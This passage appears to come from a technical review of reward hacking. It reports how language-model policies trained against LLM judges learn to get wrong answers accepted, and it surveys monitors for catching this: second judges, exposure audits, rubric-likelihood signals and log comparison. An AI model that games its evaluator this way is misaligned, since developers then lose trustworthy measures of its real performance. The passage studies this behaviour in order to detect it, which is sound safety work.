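| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 |

The lead is the log-odds that the judge ranks a correct solution above a wrong one, minus the log-odds that the policy solves a problem. Wang counted a judge as fooled once it accepted at least half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start.

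How much a policy eventually fooled its judge also depended more on the judge than on the gap. The rank correlation was −0.69 with the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones and −0.30 with the gap, but 12 combinations are too few to show statistically that the two correlations differ. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the results are little evidence about a policy much stronger than its judge.

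A judge's size alone is a poor predictor of how easily a policy can fool it. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the 0.5B policy eventually fooled a Qwen judge on 37% of the wrong answers it had initially rejected, a Llama judge on 67% and an OLMo judge on 85%. Liu and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed exploitation but did not prevent it.

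None of Wang's 12 combinations raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any check. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge probably caused its lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may have had other causes.

### Checks during training

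A judge that the policy doesn't train on can reveal exploitation. If the training judge's score rises while the other judge's falls, a constant bias in either judge can't be the cause. But if both rise, the policy may have improved or may have found a flaw that both judges share, as Liu and colleagues' policy did. The second judge can also be expensive. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they used it only at intervals.

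Verified answers are safer because a policy can't mislead a judge into accepting a wrong result. They would also catch errors that aren't on any list of suspicious patterns. In Wang's experiments, the judges mostly accepted fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum. For essays or advice, a developer can only add some questions with known answers and have people read a sample of the rest. Good results on the questions with known answers don't guarantee good essays or advice.

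Because some exploits took over later in Lyu and colleagues' runs, the exposure audit is worth repeating during training. The gap between the first and second exploit was as short as 10 steps, so an occasional audit can miss the change. Lyu and colleagues audited 4,000 answers, about 5% of those generated in a run. A pattern that never appears in a sample of that size probably has an exposure below 0.2. With a symmetrized judge, the developer should measure acceptance separately in every form as well as under the combining rule.

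Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising. The measure can't detect omissions in the rubric, because it only reflects how well the policy has learned what the rubric contains.

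Training logs can also help. Wang and colleagues built a program that compares early and late answers and looks for features that have become more common. It detected exploitation in all six runs and estimated the starting step with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three runs. All six runs contained exploitation of a single planted flaw, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

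Developers should also track the features that their symmetrization does not control for, such as length and self-praise after an order swap, or demographic commentary after the averaging that Demir and colleagues tested. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, answers became longer and contained more false claims as training went on. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every answer late in training reached the length limit. The judge's output can change too. In Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic, the judge's verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checks became more superficial.
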